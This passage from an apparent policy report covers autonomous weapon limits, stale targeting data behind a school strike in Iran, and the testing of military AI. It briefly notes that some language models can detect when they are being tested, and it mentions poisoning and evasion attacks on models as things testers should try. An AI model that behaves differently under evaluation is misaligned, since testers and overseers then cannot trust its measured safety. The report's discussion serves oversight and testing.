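| Two hours, 40 vehicles an hour | 80 | 0.4 |
| Fifteen minutes, 40 vehicles an hour | 10 | 0.05 |
| Two hours, 2 vehicles an hour | 4 | 0.02 |
| Fifteen minutes, 400 vehicles an hour | 100 | 0.5 |

These are averages for a weapon that can strike repeatedly. A weapon that destroys itself in its first attack can make only one such mistake. If it did not find a launcher first, it would make that mistake in about 33% of two-hour searches and 5% of fifteen-minute searches. The table also shows that where a weapon searches can matter more than how long it searches, since two hours over an empty road are safer than fifteen minutes over a busy one.

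A shorter search also finds fewer launchers. If launchers turn up at random throughout the two hours, cutting the search to fifteen minutes removes seven-eighths of both the correct and the wrong strikes, so the ratio between them stays the same. Time limits work much better when the army has fresh information. Suppose a reconnaissance drone has just seen a launcher on the road. The weapon has a 60% chance of finding it in the first fifteen minutes, and the rest of the search adds only 20 percentage points because the launcher has probably driven away. The first fifteen minutes then produce an expected 0.6 correct strikes and 0.05 wrong ones, while the rest of the search produces 0.2 correct strikes and 0.35 wrong ones. Stopping after fifteen minutes therefore keeps three-quarters of the expected correct strikes and avoids seven-eighths of the expected wrong ones.

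This calculation depends on the 0.5% being right. If the light changes and the weapon starts to attack 10% of civilian vehicles, it can be expected to make one wrong attack in just fifteen minutes. A cap on the number of attacks limits wrong attacks whatever the error rate is. It matters most for swarms, in which every drone runs the same model and may make the same mistake. But a cap also stops a swarm from attacking a whole column of launchers that it has correctly identified.

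The American bills turn time and area limits into design requirements, much as Directive 3000.09 already does. Coons and Reed's bill would require weapons to complete their attacks within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask an operator before continuing. Schiff's bill adds a designated set of targets and would require a commander to review any significant expansion of the targets or the area. Neither bill sets a maximum time or area. That is sensible because the right limits depend on the traffic, but a commander could comply by setting very generous ones.

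Schiff would also bar an uncrewed weapon that loses contact with its operator from selecting and attacking targets that an operator had not already selected. Of the limits in these bills, this one probably reduces operational value the most, because working through jamming is a main reason to want autonomy. The drones in Operation Spiderweb might still comply, since operators had chosen the final target groups. Harpy is harder to judge. The clause allows an operator to have selected "general classes" beforehand, so a lawyer could argue that choosing "enemy radars" before launch is enough.

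### Allowing only defence against incoming fire

Gillibrand's bill makes its main exception for operator-supervised weapons that defend a particular place or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons may attack only objects such as missiles, drones and aircraft, and only for a defined period. People must also be present at the base or on board the ship or vehicle. A Phalanx gun on a crewed warship fits this description well. Weapons that intercept surface-to-air missiles also qualify.

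A defensive gun has fewer opportunities for error than a weapon that searches for targets. It stays near what it protects and reacts to things that approach, and few civilian objects fly at a warship the way a missile does. Autonomy is also most valuable in this role, because a person may have no time to approve each shot. A country that allowed only this use would give up Harpy and every other weapon that searches for targets.

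Defensive systems can still cause fatal mistakes. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were defensive and had operators. Coons and Reed's bill would exempt such systems from its reviews if they were built to intercept sudden or massed attacks. Schiff's bill is more careful. It would exempt many supervised defences from senior review, but not if the area they fire into includes dense population or essential civilian infrastructure. There, the systems would have to be shown to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects.

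Schiff's bill also exempts purely defensive systems from most of its rules when there is no time to approve each shot and death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. The list of exempt systems appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers systems that defend against rockets, shells and missiles, and also "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff presumably meant defences against drones, but the bill as introduced exempts the drones themselves.

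The bills also differ on weapons that protect uncrewed ships and vehicles. Schiff, Coons and Reed would exempt these weapons from review if they are supervised, while Gillibrand's main exception does not cover them. Gillibrand has the better argument where friendly aircraft are nearby, because risking a pilot's life to save an uncrewed boat is harder to justify than risking it to save a crew.

### Target groups that scatter

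Many of these rules depend on an operator having selected a "specific target group", but groups can break up. For example, a tank formation sighted 20 minutes before a drone swarm takes off may scatter before the swarm arrives. According to Just Security, letting the drones hunt for single tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order, and it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike. Schiff's bill does not solve this problem because it uses the Pentagon's definition of a target group almost word for word.

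The original decision quickly loses its value as the tanks move. If they can drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction, after five minutes they could be anywhere within a circle of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, when the swarm is only just taking off, the circle covers about 310 square kilometres, and it keeps growing during the flight. Searching an area 16 times as large may take the swarm past roughly 16 times as many civilian vehicles. Hitting an enemy tank from a different formation may be a fairly minor error, but the greater danger is that the swarm will hit a tractor or a friendly tank.

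A better rule would let the operator's selection expire. The commander could set a maximum time since the group was last seen and a maximum distance from where it was seen. The drones would have to request a new decision or abandon the attack beyond either limit. Another aircraft could extend the time by keeping the tanks in view. Where jamming prevents both a new decision and continued observation, the army would lose some correct strikes. An enemy who knew the rule would scatter its tanks on purpose, though scattered tanks are less able to fight as a formation.

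### Enemies who move among civilians

An enemy can exploit limits on where autonomous weapons may be used and what they may attack by putting launchers in towns or carrying troops in buses. Under the ICRC's proposal, autonomous weapons could not attack such a bus even while it carried troops. Critics can reasonably say that this rewards an army for endangering civilians.

But the bus would be safe only from autonomous weapons. An operator could still select it and guide a weapon to it, if the attack were lawful. This is slower and may be impossible under heavy jamming, so the enemy does gain some protection. However, autonomous weapons also make the most mistakes in towns. On a street with 400 civilian vehicles an hour, the hypothetical loitering weapon could search for only 90 seconds before the expected number of wrong attacks exceeded 0.05. An army that finds this too short to be useful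 should probably use an operator there.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the United Nations meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. It said the laws of war already apply fully to weapons with AI, that such weapons could reduce harm, and that states should choose their own methods of human control. According to a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus on the expert group's report on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

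Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. Austria argues that states still need legal clarity, because many different national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC goes further and wants rules that add to the law, such as its proposed ban on targeting people, because it thinks a text that only repeats existing duties would miss the particular risks of these weapons.

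The loitering weapon example suggests that Austria and the ICRC are right that existing law has a gap. Of two commanders who both want to obey the law, one could choose a two-hour search and another a fifteen-minute one. The longer search would be expected to produce eight times as many mistakes, yet the law contains no time limit that would rule out either choice. A treaty could not easily set one, because a limit that suits an empty sea would be reckless over a town. National rules could instead require commanders to set a limit using an estimate of civilian traffic and the error rate from testing, and to record it. Such rules would need no new treaty, so even a government that shares Russia's view of the law could adopt them.

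## Keeping surveillance and target data correct

Limits on where and how long a weapon may search don't protect a building that is on the target list by mistake, because a missile aimed at fixed coordinates hits whatever is there when it arrives.

### How a target record goes wrong

Suppose a drone photographs a missile launcher beside a warehouse. An image-recognition tool flags the launcher, an analyst confirms it, and a colleague enters the warehouse in a database as a missile store. Months later, planners copy the entry to a strike list. Nobody has made a mistake yet, because the launcher was there.

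A target database might list a warehouse as an enemy site because a drone once saw enemy forces there. If the enemy then moves out and a furniture company moves in, the entry is wrong until somebody edits it. An analyst who only corrects a spelling mistake may give the entry a recent "last updated" date, although its picture is two years old. People can also lose track of where the information came from. If an allied report cites the database and an intelligence summary cites the allied report, a planner who reads both may think that two sources have confirmed what one drone saw once. Command software may also give the warehouse a higher confidence score because so many documents repeat the claim.

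If 1% of correct records become wrong each month and nobody checks them, the share that is wrong after *m* months is

$$1 - 0.99^{m}$$

| Time since the last check | Share of records that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 3 months | just under 3% |
| 2 years | 21% |
| 7 years | 57% |
| 10 years | 70% |

On a list of 1,000 targets, 214 would be wrong after two years. If analysts checked every record every three months and corrected any errors, the number would stay below 30. At half an hour per check, this would take 2,000 hours a year, roughly the work of one full-time analyst.

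The 1% is invented, and real rates must vary a lot. An airfield will probably still be an airfield in ten years, while a rented office may have a new tenant in one year. Some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

### The strike on the school in Minab

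On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

The death toll at the Minab school is not final. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, whom Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) lists as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to Associated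 Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, but a CNN report on KEYT gives the state media's figure as 168 children and 14 adults. The prosecutor's count looks the most reliable because it matches a United Nations fact-finding mission's figures. The mission attributes at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for the school.

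The building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures show separate entrances added between mid-2015 and early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database and the note never reached commanders. The Decoder reports that analysts reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database. Officers at Central Command then produced the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report cited by Middle East Eye.

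The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Old imagery is only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, so it dated from about 2019, when the entrances and the play area were already there. If that is right, someone could have seen even from the old imagery that the site had changed.

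In findings published in September, the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States acted recklessly. These findings don't mean that anyone knew the building was a school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

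The Pentagon's findings reached Central Command in April, according to KEYT, but it does not appear to have published them by early December. In October, Bloomberg reported that the defence secretary's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the midterm elections on November 3. According to Crust News, a small and openly partisan outlet that relays the Bloomberg story, the report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an "overreliance on AI".

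That last item is a change from March, when officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more probable. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same from its own sources. In August, Kane and Chaudhry still thought the evidence pointed to old intelligence and disconnected databases, not to "a discrete AI error". Both accounts could be true. Software may have passed on a wrong record unchanged, and people may have trusted the result too much. It is not publicly known whether the Maven targeting system, or the language model inside it, ever suggested or ranked this building.

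The military has also made mistakes of this kind without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. But AI can make old data more dangerous, because planners who work faster use more of the wrong records and have less time to check each one.

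### Ways to keep records correct

*Expiry dates.* The database could lock any record that nobody has checked within, say, three months. This would avoid losing many real targets only if there were enough analysts to recheck the records. If they rechecked only half of the 1,000 records in time, the other 500 would be locked, including about 485 real targets. A better rule would keep expired records available but require a new check before any strike.

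Locking outdated target data matters more than giving it an expiry date. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior American commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV is Iranian state media and has a strong motive to make the United States look bad. If the report is accurate, though, the database already had something like an expiry date, but officers could dismiss the warnings. Requiring a named senior officer to override a lock would take minutes and would at least show who had accepted the risk.

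Checking targets against a second, independent source can remove most of the wrong records. After two years without checks, the list has 786 correct records and 214 wrong ones. Suppose a second source confirms 90% of the correct records and, by mistake, 10% of the wrong ones. If the army strikes only confirmed targets, it keeps about 707 real ones and 21 wrong ones, so the share that is wrong falls from 21% to 3%. It also gives up 79 real targets, which may be worth it for buildings in a town but not for a radar that is about to guide missiles at its aircraft. The benefit disappears if the second source merely repeats the database, because it then confirms all 214 mistakes.

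*Automatic checks against lists of protected sites.* Armed forces keep lists of schools, hospitals, religious buildings and other places they should not attack. Software can compare every target with these lists in seconds. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts also want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps, and a person to review any discrepancy. This second check could well have worked in Minab, since Semafor found a fair amount of public information showing a school on the base.

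If 150 of the 1,000 targets were close to a protected site, reviewing them at half an hour each would take 75 hours, which is not much for a campaign planned over months. Blocking all 150 automatically would be a mistake, because some would be lawful targets and an enemy could protect a headquarters by adding a fake clinic to a public map. Lists of protected sites also have gaps, particularly for new buildings, so a target with no listed site nearby still needs checking. A list compiled from an army's own target database would be nearly useless, because it would omit any school the army had wrongly recorded as a barracks.

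Each fact in a database could carry a label giving the date of the picture (not of the last edit), the original source, and the name of whoever last compared the record with new evidence. A planner could then see that two reports about the warehouse come from the same drone flight. Connecting databases might have carried the analyst's 2019 note to the planners in the Minab case, but it also spreads wrong entries faster. If every copy carries its source, analysts can find all the records that depend on a bad picture and withdraw them together.

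Labeling each entry with its source does not by itself remove any targets, and it takes perhaps a minute or two per new entry. Old records take more work. If nobody remembers where a 20-year-old entry came from, its label should be "unknown", which ought to trigger a new check.

*A fresh look just before a strike* is the only one of these measures that can catch a change from last week. Its drawbacks depend almost entirely on whether the target moves. Suppose launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average and leave at random. A ten-minute check would lose about 28% of them. Checking buildings takes staff time and may sacrifice some surprise, but it loses very few targets because buildings don't move. Looking at 1,000 fixed sites for 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, or about 31 analysts working one eight-hour shift.

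The analyst also has to compare the new picture with an older one. Semafor points out that without this comparison, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the Minab site was military. A glance at a walled building inside a naval compound might only have confirmed that belief.

American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used it. Of all these options, making vetting compulsory for fixed targets seems to offer the best trade-off between reducing error and keeping operational value, because planners can do the work before a war starts. However, they would need enough staff to do it. Jack Shanahan, a retired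 general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 there was hardly anyone to fill the posts, according to The Decoder.

Human Rights Watch (2026) recommends that the military never base targeting decisions solely on automated recommendations. That is sensible, but it wouldn't fix the problem of outdated records, because a person who checks the software's recommendation against the same record will usually agree with it.

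### Mistakes about people

Records of people are more prone to error than records of buildings. A face match may identify someone who merely resembles the target. A phone match identifies a handset or SIM card, which its owner may have sold or lent. Suspicious behaviour is even harder for software to identify correctly, because a taxi driver may visit the same houses as a courier for an armed group. There may also be no reliable way to check afterwards whether an identification was correct, which makes any error rate for a system like Israel's Lavender hard to trust. In August 2021 an American strike in Afghanistan on people the military had misidentified killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, according to Crootof.

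Large searches for individuals are especially unreliable because so few of the people scanned are wanted. Suppose cameras scan a million people for 100 wanted ones, and the software recognises 99% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 99 correct matches and about 1,000 false ones, so only 9% of the matches are right. If analysts also require a phone match, which confirms 80% of the wanted people and wrongly confirms 2% of the others, about 79 correct matches and 20 false ones remain. The phone check removes about 980 false matches but also rejects about 20 correct ones, and these figures hold only if the phone data is independent of the face match.

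Inside the United States, a false match is more likely to lead to an interrogation or a place on a watchlist than to a missile strike, but the military could be watching an enormous number of people. Several bills in the Senate in 2026 would limit the military's use of AI for domestic surveillance. Liang reports that the Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill is less specific on this than rival Democratic proposals from Gillibrand, Schiff, Elissa Slotkin, and Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The House version of the defence bill leaves more to the Pentagon.

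One argument for making the law specific is that it may be the only limit left. In January the defence secretary ordered that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance. A supplier's objections won't stop a search that a vague law permits.

A rule that requires some reason to suspect each person before a search can also reduce error by reducing the number of people scanned. If investigators scanned only 1,000 people they already had reason to suspect, and 50 of the 100 wanted people were among them, the same face-matching software would find about 50 wanted people and raise one false match.

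It would also miss the other 50, which is the main argument against such a rule. A broad search might find a foreign agent whom nobody yet suspects. The military also has ordinary reasons to collect data at home, such as guarding its bases or finding survivors after a flood, and a badly written ban could hinder that work. A law that lists particular techniques will soon be outdated, because an agency could switch from recognizing faces to tracking phone locations or analyzing how people walk. Congress could avoid much of this by restricting searches for individuals without prior suspicion, whatever the technique, with narrow exceptions for bases and rescues.

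## Testing before a system is fielded

The calculations so far have assumed that the image-recognition tool finds 90% of launchers and that the loitering weapon wrongly attacks 0.5% of the civilian vehicles it passes. A real army has to discover such rates through testing and evaluation, which measure whether a system performs as required under realistic conditions.

### The procedure, step by step

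Testers first need a statement of the task and the conditions. "Find missile launchers" is too vague to test. A tool can pass or fail a requirement to "flag at least 90% of launchers and no more than 2% of other vehicles, in daylight drone pictures of desert or farmland," and a commander who reads that requirement can see that nobody has tested the tool at night. Choosing the measure is hard because a tool with a good technical score may still perform poorly in operations. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank study of Pentagon testing, recommends that developers agree on the measures with testers and operators early and keep revising them.

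The next step is to give trained analysts the same pictures and the same time limit, as the 18th Airborne Corps did with Maven. Without this human baseline, nobody can say whether missing 10% of launchers is good or bad. Testers should also measure how analysts perform with the tool, since that is how the army will use it. A tool that outperforms analysts working alone can still make them worse if they stop looking at anything it hasn't flagged.

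The next step is a test on unseen data, because a model can do well on familiar pictures by memorising them. The main American rules for operational tests of AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), separate four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set, tune it with another and share a third with the testers. The fourth shares no pictures with the others, and developers never see it. Small leaks of data between the sets can spoil the test. If developers cut a drone video into frames and assign them to the sets at random, the test will include the same truck that appeared in the training data, filmed one second later.

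Stored pictures can't reproduce a jammed data link or a tired crew, so the system also needs a test in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) distinguishes developmental testing, which checks a system against its contract, from operational testing, which measures whether representative personnel can accomplish the mission with it in the planned environment. Testers should use the hardware the model will run on in the field, because engineers often have to shrink a model to fit it inside a drone, and this can change its behaviour.

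After that, a skilled opponent should try to fool the system. The manual requires attacks such as poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from, and evasion, which means disguising an object so that the model gets it wrong. Changes to the input that are too small to detect can alter the output, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored cybersecurity information centre. The testers should report how much effort each attack took, because an army can tolerate a disguise that took specialists two months and a copy of the model, but not one that two conscripts found in an afternoon with a tarpaulin. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to submit a certification to Congress before eliminating certain cyber teams that do this work in operational tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence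 Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

A model needs testing again after every software update, because retraining it to recognise a new launcher can make it worse at recognising the old ones. Running stored pictures through the new version may take only hours, so an army can do that each time and keep live trials for the conditions that the update affects. But the hidden pictures become a less reliable test with repeated use. If a developer submits 20 versions and keeps whichever scores best, part of that score is due to luck. The Department of Defense manual calls for the hidden set to grow over time, which helps.

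### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers drive civilian vehicles past the loitering weapon, one per trial, with the warhead removed, and it never tries to attack one. If its true rate of wrong attacks is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is $(1-p)^n$. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. For large *n* that leaves roughly

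$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Ten demonstrations without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

The 299 trials cover only one set of conditions. Four terrains, three kinds of weather and two sensors make 24 combinations, which would take 7,176 trials. At half an hour per trial and ten hours a day, four test ranges would need about 90 days. The trials must also be independent of each other, because 299 passes by the same bus on one afternoon would show only how the system handles that bus.

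A test that allows no failures will often reject a weapon that meets the limit. The weapon in the earlier example had a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, yet it would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Even a weapon with a rate of 0.1% would have less than one chance in 1,000 of getting through all 7,176. A sensible plan therefore allows a few failures and adds trials to compensate. One failure in 473 trials, or two in 628, supports the same claim as none in 299. Testers have to choose a plan before they start, because a supplier who can keep adding trials until the result looks good has a better chance of getting a bad system through.

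The army has two defensible ways to reduce the number of trials. It could test twelve combinations, chosen to pair every terrain with every kind of weather, and each sensor with every terrain and with every kind of weather. That halves the number of trials to 3,588, but it could miss a fault that appears only when the thermal sensor is used in forest in rain. Or the army could test the weapon only in desert, which leaves six combinations and 1,794 trials, and forbid its use in any other terrain until it has been tested there.

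The image-recognition tool needs a different calculation, because testers expect it to make some errors and are trying to estimate how many. One day's pictures, in which the tool found 90 launchers and raised 198 false alarms, are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate fairly precisely, at between 1.7% and 2.3%. The share of launchers it finds could be anywhere from 83% to 94%, and narrowing that to within two points either way takes about 860 launchers. Launchers are rare, so the miss rate is harder to measure. The average can also hide complete failure in one set of conditions. If four of the 100 launchers stood in snow and the tool missed all four, it would still score 90% by finding 90 of the other 96.

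### What simulation can replace

Simulation seems the obvious alternative to 7,176 live trials. The US Army's test command has digital models of its vehicle ranges. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that, according to the command's officials, these models allow them to run far more repetitions than they could on physical ranges and to add weather that may not occur on the day of a live test. Simulation is also the only good way to test how a system handles some dangerous events, such as a weapon losing its navigation over a crowded town.

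But a simulated forest contains only what its programmers put there. If they gave wet camouflage netting the wrong heat signature, a million runs would repeat the mistake, and the formula above would give a tiny failure rate that doesn't apply to a real forest. The problem is worse if developers trained the model on pictures from the same simulator. Simulation is much more reliable for testing behaviour that doesn't depend on exactly how things look, such as whether a drone turns back at a boundary or whether twenty drones all choose the same target.

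An army can find out how far to trust a simulator by running some of the same trials in simulation and live. If the simulator predicts failures in 0.4% of desert trials but the weapon fails in nine of 299 live ones, or 3%, the simulated desert results can't be relied on until testers explain the difference. If the two agree across several terrains, testers can reasonably use simulation to fill in the conditions between them, though not for snow without live trials in snow. The Department of Defense manual likewise treats simulation as a complement to live data and requires testers to validate it. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon supply common, validated tools so that each contractor doesn't build its own. That seems right, especially since the Defense Science Board found that the department lacks common standards for representing environments and systems digitally.

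### What mathematical proof adds

For some parts of a weapon, engineers can use formal verification, which gives stronger assurance than testing a sample of cases. They state a property precisely and prove that the program has it for every permitted input, with a computer checking each step. One good candidate is the property that the program never releases a munition when its calculated position is outside the permitted area. Another is that, after a valid abort signal, the program sends no command to fire until an operator rearms it. A proof rules out violations of the abort property as long as its assumptions hold, whereas even 2,995 flawless trials would be consistent with the abort failing almost once in 1,000 attempts.

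The assumptions can fail, for example if an enemy feeds the weapon a false position or jams the abort signal. Somebody also has to state the right property. If a planner enters one corner of the permitted area wrongly, the weapon will stay inside the wrong boundary.

Nobody can prove mathematically that an image tool recognises a launcher. A proof needs an exact definition, and nobody can define in terms of pixels which pictures show a launcher, which is why developers use machine learning for the task. Engineers can prove narrower things, for example that slightly changing the pixels of one picture won't change its label, but that label may already be wrong.

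Cost used to be the main reason for leaving proofs out. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write much of such a proof, which makes the method far cheaper. A boundary function can also be a fairly small program, so a ministry can reasonably ask its supplier for a proof. The proof would limit only where mistakes happen, since a weapon that misidentifies tractors as tanks will still attack tractors inside the boundary.

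### Who does the testing

In the United States, the armed services run most tests themselves. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office inside the Pentagon, approves the test plans for major programmes and judges whether the tests were adequate. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests.

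The written guidance is good. Besides the manual on operational tests, the Department of Defense has two guides to developmental testing, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). But GAO notes that programmes are generally free to ignore test guidance. Although the manual is binding, it leaves the pass mark and the number of trials to each programme. It also doesn't apply to generative AI, which includes the language models that now help to produce target lists. This is a serious gap, particularly because some of those models can detect when they are being tested.

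There are also far fewer people to check the tests. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the test office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). It had 94 people at the time, 82 of them civilians, according to DefenseScoop. A critical letter by two Democratic lawmakers, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites a June 2026 GAO audit that gives 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, a figure that presumably includes vacancies. The order also removed most of the office's 100 to 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025).

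The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports from the same audit that as of February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons. The auditors were concerned that the services might be using fast-track routes to avoid operational testing altogether.

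The defence secretary defended the cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office by saying that it did redundant work that the law doesn't require, and that this slowed the delivery of weapons. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said that second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. This is plausible, because the services still run their own tests and nobody has publicly traced a faulty AI system to the cuts. But a service that badly wants a weapon has a reason to grade it generously, and AI tests need specialists. Remaining staff told auditors that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they don't know, or both. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the office removed its public reports from its website, so outsiders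 can't easily check the results.

The Pentagon's AI office is short of people too. Its Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through rigorous testing and monitoring, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), which counts 378 uses of AI across the department. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten posts in February. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The division leaves much of the work to the services and agencies, but three people can't look closely at more than a few of the 378 uses.

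U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) required the Pentagon to set up an assessment team by June 1, 2026. The team has until June 2027 to write a standard way of assessing AI models, and the Pentagon must assess its major systems by January 2028. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025) required the Pentagon to set up a task force by April 1, 2026 to spread the use of sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI without affecting live systems. As of early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have announced either the team or the task force. Congress may know more, since the law requires private or public briefings on both. The AI office runs "policy sandboxes", but these are reviews that compare uses of AI with existing policy.

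Even if both bodies exist, they may do little for targeting. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that the law sets no performance thresholds and that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year. A targeting tool used by ten 20-person cells would have 200 users, too few to qualify. The sandboxes are also meant at least as much for training and familiarisation as for finding faults.

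Timing is another weakness. In December 2025 GAO found that Pentagon test policies mostly did not provide for involving testers early, testing in repeated short cycles or collecting user feedback throughout. These gaps were worst in the two purchasing routes that account for most spending on weapons. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the lawmakers' letter.

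Britain relies more on the teams that build or buy the system. The Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), directs those teams on how to govern, develop and assure a system throughout its life, including its safety and security. This makes it harder to treat testing as a single final step, but somebody independent still needs to check the teams' work because they want their projects to succeed.

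### Full testing, staged release or testing in use

An army can finish all its tests before fielding a system, give the system to a few units first and then widen its use, or give it to every unit at once and learn from what happens. The image-recognition tool can be used to compare these options. Suppose full testing takes 90 days. In a staged release, the army tests the tool for 22 days in the conditions that the first units will meet, and then gives it to two of its 20 units for 30 days. Each unit examines 500 vehicles a day, out of a total of 10,000. Each day of delay means 10 launcher sightings instead of 90. Suppose also that the tests miss a flaw that raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10% when the crops turn brown, and that users take ten days to notice it.

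| Option | Days until every unit has the tool | Launcher sightings lost | Extra false alarms from the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full testing, then every unit | 90 | 7,200 | 7,920 |
| Short tests, then two units, then every unit | 52 | 3,920 | 792 |
| Every unit at once | 0 | 0 | 7,920 |

The table leaves out that full testing is more likely to catch the flaw before the tool is fielded. But a flaw that testing misses reaches the whole army at once. Staged release limits the damage only if the flaw appears while just the first two units have the tool. A spring trial, for example, would miss a flaw that appears only at harvest time.

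As with the threshold, the right choice depends on what happens after a flag. At five minutes each, 7,920 extra false alarms waste 660 hours of analysts' time. That is tolerable, so an army at war could defend even the immediate release of a tool that only directs analysts' attention. If flags lead to strikes with little checking, even 792 false alarms would be appalling. A weapon that selects its own targets should pass tests for its worst failures before any unit gets it, and should still go to a few units first. Those units could begin by running it without a warhead, or without acting on its output, and comparing its choices with their own. The ministry should decide in advance what result would justify wider release and who can stop it, or the trial will turn into normal use. The Pentagon's goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their release makes full testing of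 those models almost impossible.

Ukraine has gone furthest in testing weapons in combat. In July 2025 its state-backed defence technology group, Brave1, invited foreign companies to send new weapons to the front. Reuters reported that the companies would train soldiers online and then wait for reports from their units. The front is more realistic than any test range, but these reports are a poor measure of how many targets a system misses, because soldiers can't report a launcher that nobody saw.

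### When delay costs lives

The strongest objection to all this is that soldiers and civilians die while testers fill in their tables. If a weapon would save *B* lives a day, a test that lasts *d* days costs *dB* lives. It is worth running if *q*, the chance that it finds a serious flaw, multiplied by *H*, the number of people the flaw would have killed before anyone traced it, is larger:

$$qH > dB$$

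Suppose a weapon would save two lives a day but has a 20% chance of hiding a flaw that would kill 300 people. Ninety days of testing that was certain to find the flaw would prevent 60 deaths on average, but the delay would lead to 180, so the testing would do more harm than good. A ten-day test aimed at the worst failures, with an 80% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, would prevent 48 deaths on average, and the delay would lead to 20.

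These numbers are invented, and in a real war nobody knows *q* or *H* with any confidence. Nobody knows *B* without some testing either, since an untested weapon may save no one. An unreliable weapon can harm the soldiers carrying it, as the M16 did. In peacetime *B* is close to zero, which is a strong reason to do the long tests then.

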